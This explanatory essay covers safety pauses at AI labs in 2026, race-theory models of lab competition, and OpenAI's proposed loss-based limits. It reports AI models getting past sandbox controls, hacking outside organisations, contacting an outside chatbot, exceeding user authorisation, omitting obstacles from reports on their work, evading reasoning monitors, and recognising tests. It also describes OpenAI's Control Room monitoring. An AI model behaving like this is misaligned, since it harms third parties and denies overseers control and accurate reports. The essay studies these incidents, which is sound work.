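A lead of a few weeks or months gives a lab time for some useful safety work, if it is willing to let rivals narrow the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI, which alternated at the top of the public rankings in 2026, both stopped or delayed work that year and gave safety as a reason. Some of these decisions slowed their research, while others only reduced their sales.

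A lab gives up part of its lead when it delays a training run, keeps a new model from the researchers who would use it to build the next one, or moves staff or computing power from making models more capable to making them safer.

A lab that holds back a release loses revenue and may lose customers to competitors. But if its staff keep using the model, its research continues at the same pace. It may even speed up for a while, since chips that would have served customers are free for experiments.

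### A policy that depends on the lead

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

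The change turns the argument for a private lead into a rule. But the relevant lead is between internal models, and Anthropic can't see OpenAI's. A company that wanted to continue could nearly always say it wasn't sure it was far enough ahead.

On the day the policy took effect, Anthropic also opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use. Based on later scores, the model was probably more than five months ahead of anything on the market, so this was a good test of whether a large lead made Anthropic more cautious about internal use. Anthropic held the model back only for its 24-hour review, and then used it for research. This was consistent with the policy, because Anthropic considered the risk very low, and OpenAI may have had a comparable model in-house.

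### What the Mythos delay cost

Anthropic was much more patient about selling Mythos. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches newsletter post that is very critical of Anthropic.

Public scores support his view. By the time Fable 5 went on sale in June, OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored almost as well, so Anthropic had given up most of its lead in publicly available models.

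The lab kept its lead internally because its staff used Mythos Preview throughout the release delay. The delay was expensive and helped the partners who were fixing their software, so it deserves credit as a safety measure, but it did not slow the research that led to the next model.

### OpenAI's first pause of 2026

OpenAI withdrew a model from its own staff before the better-known pauses of the summer. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and was being used under monitoring by a limited group inside the company. The model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had stopped. In one test, staff told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it got past the controls on its environment and posted them on a public website.

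OpenAI cut off access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added a monitor that tracks a whole session instead of checking each action separately. It then restored limited access, several weeks before it published its account on 20 July. OpenAI doesn't say how long the pause lasted.

This is a clear case of a lab restricting internal use for safety, because researchers lost a tool they were already using. The restriction probably did not reduce OpenAI's lead much, since few people had access to the model. The case also supports the argument for letting staff use a model before the public does, because staff noticed behaviour in daily work that the existing tests had missed.

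### The Hugging Face breach and the August pauses

The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), which does not name them. OpenAI had not released the main model, but that did not protect Hugging Face or the other services.

OpenAI's response slowed its research. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research computers wherever the models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then decided case by case what else could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

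OpenAI kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August while it still held back some smaller experimental runs. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." This is OpenAI's own account, but it is plausible because reinforcement learning is a major part of how labs now improve their models.

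OpenAI had another reason besides the breach. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a then-unreleased model that had played no part in the breach. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a set of safety rules first published in 2023, required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first.

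The Astra slowdown is the best example in OpenAI's record of a rule working as intended. The company had written down a threshold years earlier, and it slowed development when a model seemed to reach it. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its August measures as a whole were part of a broader tightening of standards and not simply a reaction to the breach. This is convincing for the Astra measures but less so for the pause in reinforcement learning, because OpenAI named the breach in its own post as one of the two developments behind its new urgency.

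After reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reported in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (sets of simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks. Halting evaluations makes outsiders safer without slowing research much, but pausing environments can slow it considerably, depending on how much of the training takes place in them.

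The two leading labs were holding back parts of their training at roughly the same time, so the August pauses put each at less of a competitive disadvantage than pausing alone would have. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of whether a lab would give up a lead voluntarily, particularly since OpenAI did not hold the top public score in August.

### The September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had to stop again within weeks. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*. An automated monitor caught it, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October, when it resumed with the models cut off from the internet. Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so the pause lasted at most 11 days.

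In the same period, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update planned for October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). It was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

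The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, 50 days after news of the decision. A model that goes beyond its instructions is risky for customers, and OpenAI gave up seven weeks of sales to avoid selling one. But OpenAI's statements don't suggest that staff stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra. They might reasonably have kept using it under closer supervision than customers could provide, in which case OpenAI kept the research benefit.

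The delay also may not have improved safety much. In OpenAI's tests, which thezvi discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most measures of alignment. It was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The first problem closely resembles one of the reasons OpenAI gave for rejecting GPT-6.1. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse, and seven weeks of work may have fixed most of its problems. Even so, OpenAI ended up roughly where it had been in September on alignment, with a more capable model. thezvi regards unchanged scores as a decline, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

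### OpenAI's November account

On 18 November, OpenAI acknowledged in a post the pauses in training and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the company had needed more time to bring the model up to its internal standards. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) notes that OpenAI had not suspended releases in general. The company had released GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol the day before the post, and began offering another version of Sol in ChatGPT on 23 November.

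OpenAI has made a lasting change that may matter more than these short pauses. It has built a system called Control Room that gives every research job an identifier. The software running a model requests permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer, so staff or an automated monitor can stop a job within 35 seconds. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety justification. If Control Room fails, no frontier research requests can go through until it is working again.

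Requiring a written justification restricts internal use every day, not just after something goes wrong. It doesn't have to slow research much, since a justification may take only minutes to write. Its value depends on how often OpenAI rejects justifications, and the company could publish that rate without revealing anything about its methods.

On 30 November, OpenAI also called for limits on AI in general, asking every frontier lab to commit to giving up superintelligence rather than losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or means of enforcement. OpenAI gives up nothing by making the statement until it includes at least one of these.

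### Anthropic's delayed training run

Anthropic delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. The delay was meant to protect model weights from theft and improve alignment, and Amodei said that no incident or credible fear of one had prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will wait longer if its safeguards are not ready by January.

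Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" when American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. At face value, six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that his group's model of AI progress implies the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

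The estimates differ so much because Anthropic is still doing research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller-scale development continues during the delay. When the big run starts in January, it can use whatever Anthropic's researchers have learned since November, so the model should be better than the one they would have trained in the autumn. In the earlier formula for the margin that remains after safety work, $L - cT$, Lifland's figure puts *c*, the share of normal progress given up, at about

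$$\frac{2.5\ \text{days}}{42\ \text{days}} \approx 0.06$$

Anthropic's next big model may reach customers six weeks late, which would hurt it commercially, but Lifland estimates that the delay uses up only about 3% of a three-month research lead. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but the reasoning behind it is sound. Delaying one training run slows a lab much less than delaying all its research by the same amount of time.

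Outsiders can't check that Anthropic planned to start in November. Tech Trenches complains about this, but also provides the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, filed on 26 October, had already disclosed that the company chose to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect its weights. This is better evidence than an essay because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures might slow the company's progress relative to competitors.

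The delay also benefits Anthropic commercially, because better protection against theft helps preserve its lead. Its plan to move more research into secure computing clusters to guard its methods does the same. A company that cared only about staying ahead would do some of this work too. The time spent on alignment is a better sign of concern for safety, but Anthropic has not said how it divides the six weeks between security and alignment.

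### A two-week wait before research use

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. During that time, staff may use the model for safety and security research once Anthropic has judged it safe for internal use. Lifland and colleagues proposed a similar wait of nine months.

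Unlike a delayed release, this directly reduces the advantage from a private model. If the new model speeds up research by a factor of 1.5 and the old one by 1.3, a lab that waits two weeks loses the equivalent of 2.8 days of unaided research. With speedups of 3 and 1.5, it loses 21 days. Lifland estimates that following the rule while AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all office work by about four. He considers this more valuable than the six-week delay.

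The rule may be hard to enforce even for Anthropic. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as work on capabilities, and that no outsider is known to check the 14 days or see a log of who used the model. OpenAI's work on its long-running model shows that the two kinds of research can overlap. OpenAI found that its models forgot instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember kept them better aligned. The same training presumably also makes a model more useful to customers.

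### Planned and unplanned pauses

The table separates what prompted each measure from how it affected the lab's research. The last column is a judgement based on what the labs have disclosed.

| Measure | Length | What prompted it | Effect on the lab's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic reviews Mythos Preview before internal use | 24 hours | Early signs of a large jump in ability | Very small |
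| Anthropic holds back a Mythos-class model from the public | 105 days | Test results | None |
| OpenAI withdraws its long-running model from staff | Not disclosed | Incidents | Probably small |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning in the summer | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Mainly the Hugging Face breach | Considerable |
| OpenAI slows work on Astra | Varied by task | Test results and an existing rule | Considerable |
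| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Apparently its own incidents | Unclear |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable training in September | At most 11 days | An incident | Considerable but brief |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 50 days until its replacement | Test results | None known |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | At least six weeks | A plan | Probably small |

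Seven of these nine measures restricted training or internal use, and four of the seven followed an incident. The list excludes the suspension of Fable 5 in June because the US government forced it. thezvi makes a similar distinction in his response to Amodei's essay, where he says he thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

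A pause after an incident is weaker evidence for the value of a lead, because a company whose models have just hacked third parties has legal and commercial reasons to stop whether or not it is ahead. The pauses do show that large labs can halt important training for a week or two without collapsing or losing their place near the front, which somewhat weakens the claim that competition makes any pause impossible.

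The planned measures are closer to what supporters of a private lead have in mind. They slowed research by a day in February, by an uncertain amount in August and perhaps by a few days at the end of the year. Together, these delays are far shorter than the extra year or two of alignment work that Amodei believes could greatly reduce the risk.

### Staff, computing power and safety research

Moving staff off capabilities research can slow it for longer than a short pause would. Anthropic has transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models). It is moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Because talent is scarcer than money at the frontier, this may be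 Anthropic's largest sacrifice for safety so far.

It's hard to be sure without knowing how many people still work on capabilities, or how many of the transfers went to security instead of alignment. Mathur reports that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, which suggests security needed plenty of staff. Amodei wrote in September that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but gave no figure.

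OpenAI has published one number on computing power, an estimate that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors. The share of the company's total computing depends on how much activity is monitored. If that activity took up 30% of OpenAI's chips, monitoring it would need another 6%. Monitoring protects against the models OpenAI already has but does little to solve the problem of aligning later ones. OpenAI said in August that it was increasing the computing for research into how its systems reason and act, but did not say by how much.

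Private models can also do some of the safety research. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment needed 800 cumulative hours, which ten agents working in parallel could complete in just over three days. Anthropic's 14-day wait before anyone may use a new model to build a successor is therefore long enough to run several experiments of that size with the new model.

It is unclear whether Anthropic will use the two-week wait for safety research. People would still have to choose the problems and check the model's answers, and two weeks is a short time for that. A lab could make the most of the wait by preparing its safety experiments while the model is still training.

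### Whether followers are less careful

If being ahead lets a lab be careful, we would expect followers to take fewer precautions, and the public record of 2026 partly fits this. The two leading labs account for most of the known pauses, and thezvi values the risk reports from Anthropic and OpenAI, and sometimes Google's. He worries that xAI or Meta could easily satisfy a legal duty to write such reports without revealing much. He has the same worry about the leaders, since Anthropic already wrote a framework to comply with California's law that is separate from its own policy.

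Disclosure of incidents shows a similar but weaker pattern. Google reported on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during a test in May. Anthropic published its three cases after its own review, nine days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. Meta disclosed on 5 August that its Muse model had hacked another company, and blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security startup. Meta was therefore quicker to disclose than Google, although the two were about equally far behind the leading labs.

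Labs behind the leaders can evidently hold back a release too. Meta delayed the launch of a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in September, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

Chinese labs that publish their weights have to take nearly all their precautions before release. One of them, Z.ai, released GLM-5.3, the open model that Lambert compared to Mythos, within months of Anthropic deciding to keep Mythos Preview off the market. Z.ai's choice was riskier, though by the autumn defenders had had several months to prepare.

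Counting pauses may exaggerate how careful the leaders are, because a lab with a more capable model has more to pause. Most followers have not trained, or have not disclosed, a model that could break into several companies from a test environment. Outsiders also watch the leaders more closely. Anthropic has the strongest reputation for care, but a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that it is not a safe lab, according to Tech Trenches.

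Following one lab over time avoids some of these problems. At the end of July 2025, Anthropic trailed the best public model, and its promise to pause did not depend on having a lead. Seven months later, it had Mythos Preview and probably the largest lead in its history, and it made the promise conditional. Later in 2026, it did more for safety than the new policy seems to have required, but by then its models had hacked three organisations and OpenAI was close behind or ahead. Anthropic's caution seems to have followed evidence of danger more closely than the size of its lead.

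## How hidden capabilities change the race between labs

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a short mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI, based on the idea that a lead lets a lab be more careful. In the model, the danger also depends on what the teams know about each other, so the paper is useful for thinking about AI models that no outsider has seen.

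### How a lead buys safety

Each team in the race has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much they mind losing, from 0 for a team that doesn't care who wins to 1 for a team that considers losing as bad as a disaster.

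Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning. If it chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*, and its expected payoff is then about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The follower therefore has no reason to cut corners as long as

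$$s(1-e) \ge s - D, \quad \text{or} \quad s \le \frac{D}{e}$$

The leader chooses the highest safety that meets this condition, which is *D*/*e*, or 1 if *D*/*e* is greater than 1. When *e* is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety of 0.2 and an 80% chance of disaster, and raising the lead to 0.5 gives a safety of 0.5 and a 50% chance. These numbers don't correspond to months or index points, so only the direction of the change is informative.

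A private AI model that makes the leader more capable increases *D*, which makes the race safer. Helping the follower reduces *D* at first, which makes the race more dangerous. If a public release shrank the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the chance of disaster would rise from 80% to 90%, and if the teams drew level, disaster would be certain. The risk would fall again only once the follower had overtaken the leader and begun to pull away.

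This seems to support letting a leading lab keep its best model to itself, but it doesn't distinguish careful leaders from careless ones. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same *e* and the same dislike of disaster. They also assume that the only drawback of safety is losing ground in the race, so every leader takes all the precautions its lead allows. A real lab that thought the danger was exaggerated could use its lead to earn more money instead.

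The follower's attitude also matters, because the follower decides whether to cut corners. Since *e* measures the loss from being beaten relative to the loss from a disaster, a follower that takes disaster half as seriously has twice the *e*. If its *e* rises from 0.5 to 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead has to reduce its safety from 0.4 to 0.2. A careful lab may therefore take more risks if the lab behind it is careless.

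### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. A lab may be in the second group if it knows exactly how many researchers and chips it has but not how hard the goal is. In both cases, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. When *μ* is large, skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners.

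If neither of two teams knows anything, they choose the same safety. Reducing it by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the cost balance when

$$\frac{se}{\mu} = \frac{1}{2}, \quad \text{or} \quad s = \frac{\mu}{2e}$$

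again with a maximum of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to the same maximum. Stronger teams take more precautions because they are more likely to be ahead. With an *e* of 1, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety of 0.5. If it knew that its rival had a capability of 0.9, it would choose only 0.1, so secrecy makes this race safer. But secrecy makes the race less safe when a weak team is ahead of an even weaker one. A team with a capability of 0.4 chooses a safety of 0.2 if it knows only its own capability, but it would choose 0.4 if it knew that its rival's capability was 0.

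The table shows the overall chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| How much teams mind losing (*e*) | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

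Ignorance is safest in every row of the table. Whether secrecy is safer than openness depends on how much skill matters in the race. The danger comes from races between two weak teams under secrecy, and from races between two closely matched teams under openness. As skill becomes more important, pairs of weak teams become rare faster than closely matched pairs do, so secrecy becomes safer than openness. The top AI labs are strong and closely matched, at least on public scores, which would favour secrecy if the best team always won.

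### Luck and frustrated followers

In a real race, the weaker team sometimes wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the model. They write about two states developing a dangerous military technology and keep most of the earlier assumptions. If the first side's score is higher by *k*, it wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp(-mk)}$$

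where *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. With *k* at 0.2, the first side wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners does more to help a side win. Openness is safer than secrecy unless the race is very decisive. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, secrecy becomes safer when *m*, the measure of decisiveness, passes 6. At that level, a side with an advantage of 0.2 wins about 77% of the time.

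The top public score in AI changed hands between labs ten times in two and a half years, so small leads do not seem to have been decisive. On this model, that is a reason for labs to be open about their capabilities now. Openness would become a worse idea if automated research let a small lead grow by itself. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the race for the atomic bomb also became more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast the remaining work quite accurately, and it spent heavily to finish first.

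Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe what happened when states misjudged each other. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages." The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build long-range missiles. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 of them and the Soviet Union had four. Underestimating the Soviet Union had a similar effect. When the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed American leaders that they were narrowly behind, they sped up their own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without prompting its rivals to do the same.

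These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, because the researchers chose examples that fit. The missile case is still a good warning to any lab tempted to exaggerate its internal models' capabilities.

Two extensions of the basic model fit AI labs better than the basic model does. In one, the losing side can also cause a disaster while testing its technology, and both sides take fewer precautions because each gets only part of the benefit. The Hugging Face attack was a much smaller accident of this kind, since OpenAI's model did its damage before anyone had won the race. In the other, states differ in how much they fear a disaster, and a democracy chooses less safety when racing a less cautious autocracy than when racing another democracy.

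*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models the race over time. Knowledge of a technology has three levels, and two states can each see which level the other has reached. In every round, each state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. At the top level, the technology is safe. Before that, a state can wait or use the version it has. A more powerful version improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt the two states alike. A state is always better off losing than suffering a disaster.

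A simplified version shows when a follower would gamble. Suppose waiting means certain defeat, while using the technology now gives a probability *p* of winning, a probability *d* of disaster, and defeat otherwise. Gambling is then the better choice if

$$e > \frac{d}{p+d}$$

If gambling carries a 10% risk of disaster, a follower with a 30% chance of winning will gamble when it considers losing more than a quarter as bad as a disaster. If its chance of winning is only 2%, it will gamble only when it considers losing more than 83% as bad. Followers therefore usually hold back when they have almost no chance of winning, but a capable follower that badly wants to win will take the risk.

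In the second case, Stafford and colleagues find that the race becomes safer if the follower catches up, because it can then compete using a version it understands better. This contradicts the idea that a larger lead is always safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the follower cannot win by gambling, because the leader knows how capable the follower is and leaves it no way to gain from the risk. If luck gives followers a real chance, a private AI model might extend a lead just enough to make a capable rival reckless. Only a much larger lead would make that rival give up.

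### How rivals respond to a lead they cannot see

Armstrong and colleagues don't consider followers with mistaken beliefs, but their formula can be adapted to include them. Suppose *e* is 0.5 and the leader is ahead by 0.5. If the follower knows the size of the lead, the leader can be completely safe. If the follower thinks the lead is only 0.1, it expects the leader to choose a safety of 0.2, and it cuts its own to 0.1 to keep up. The leader must then limit its safety to 0.6 to stay ahead, so the chance of disaster rises from zero to 40%.

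The opposite mistake, overestimating the lead, makes disaster less likely. If the lead is really 0.1 but the follower believes it is 0.5, the follower chooses a safety level of 0.5. The leader can then choose 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 40%. Both examples assume that the leader knows what the follower believes. They suggest that a leader who hides a large lead gives up some of the safety that the lead could provide.

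Labs can easily underestimate each other. In February 2026, public scores put OpenAI ahead, although Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview. On 15 October, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told employees that Microsoft had a stronger base model (one that has been through pretraining only) than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that he was relying on private tests and on technical information about OpenAI's models. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so it probably knows more about those models than most competitors do. But GPT-5.6 Sol had been on sale since July, and OpenAI had already released a stronger model.

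Followers can also overestimate what a leader needed to get ahead. In December, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that people tend to overestimate the computing power used to train its models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the threshold for California's SB 53. A follower that had assumed it could not afford such a training run might now try one, which could turn it from a hopeless follower into a capable one, in Stafford and colleagues' terms.

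A lab that suspects a rival has a much better private model might shorten its own safety tests. Models of races between labs predict this if the lab thinks it could still win. The prediction is hard to check because a lab that shortened its tests for this reason would be unlikely to say so.

A follower can also respond by copying the leader, through hiring or theft. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying gave the Soviet Union the atomic bomb a year or two sooner. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a follower that gains ground this way makes the race more dangerous until it overtakes the leader.

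A follower with little hope of winning could also publish its weights, since it would have less to lose. None of these race models includes that choice, but their results suggest two opposite effects. Open weights could bring more teams into the race. With *e* and *μ* both at 1 and all capabilities public, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 67% to 83%. But if everyone soon gets similar technology, losing may matter less, which would mean a lower *e*. Lowering *e* from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety of a leader that is 0.2 ahead. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

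Finally, a follower might give up, as a careful leader would want, but only if it believed that the lead was real and too large to overcome. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, this belief is partly why countries such as Argentina and Brazil, which could build nuclear weapons, have not tried to race the nuclear powers, whose stockpiles are mostly public knowledge. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries and the follower agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. A follower is unlikely to accept such a deal if it cannot tell how far behind it is.

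### OpenAI's disclosure of November 2026

Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave up some secrecy in the hope of reaching an agreement. His essay *Perplexity and Intelligence* contains measurements of the company's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and of an unreleased model from November.

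The measurements are of pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss is lower when a base model gives higher probabilities to the correct next tokens in text it has not seen before. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it kept out of training, and labs normally treat such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI reported a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

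Pachocki acknowledges that publishing the figures "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it. Competitors can learn from the figures that OpenAI has something better than its public models, and roughly how good a base model was when it started to do important mathematics, but not how OpenAI achieved its results. A competitor that can measure its own models in a comparable way can now use the figures as a target.

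### The proposed common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, that no lab would cross until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. He worries that AI could produce a rush of discoveries about pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for research on alignment and monitoring to keep up. He also wants labs to have common ways of testing such models by the time anyone first uses them, which would include a lab's own staff.

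A lab can measure loss during pretraining, before it has a finished model to give to employees, so a limit based on loss could apply before internal use begins.

The proposal lacks details it needs to work. Pachocki named neither the first limit nor a starting date, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it. A lab with a hidden model could cross an unverified limit without anyone noticing.

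If every lab obeyed a limit, the leader would reach it first and wait while its followers caught up. They would all start level when the limit was lifted, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Stafford and colleagues' results are more encouraging, since no lab would be a frustrated follower. Pachocki wants a series of limits, and if each were only slightly higher than the last, labs would gain less from racing to the next one. Better monitoring should also make it easier to be safe.

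### Whether loss is the right measure

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. Labs test on different data, and loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. Loss also leaves out improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching a model to reason at length. Nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, and near that minimum a small improvement might mean a large jump in intelligence.

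Labs also divide text into tokens differently. If one lab's tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, so its model can have a higher loss without being worse. thezvi reports a concern that changing the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted OpenAI's curve. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI's test sample is small. But he considers the disclosure very useful and thinks changes within one lab's series matter most at first.

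The most damaging criticism comes from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models, which he scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

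| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on Epoch's index, which is more than a year of progress at the recent pace. Two labs could therefore publish identical losses while one had a large hidden lead. A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was much more capable.

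Kaplan also warns that labs could manipulate the measure, for example by leaving certain kinds of code out of the training data so that a model looks weaker on a test made of such code. A limit on pretraining alone might push labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat. In Anthropic's recent tests, models with more pretraining showed less misalignment, with scores falling from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the large Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that this trend is hard to interpret because models are also getting better at recognising tests.

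These objections are strong against using loss alone but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which also mentions "other measurements". A joint limit on loss and on capability after training would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3.

### How other labs responded

Microsoft answered within a day or so. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base on OpenAI's data and reported a loss of 0.819, which Suleyman described as in the same ballpark as GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. He had made a stronger claim to employees in October. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the figures are directly comparable. Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test data a special case and suggested that other labs might report loss per byte of text, which depends less on the tokenizer.

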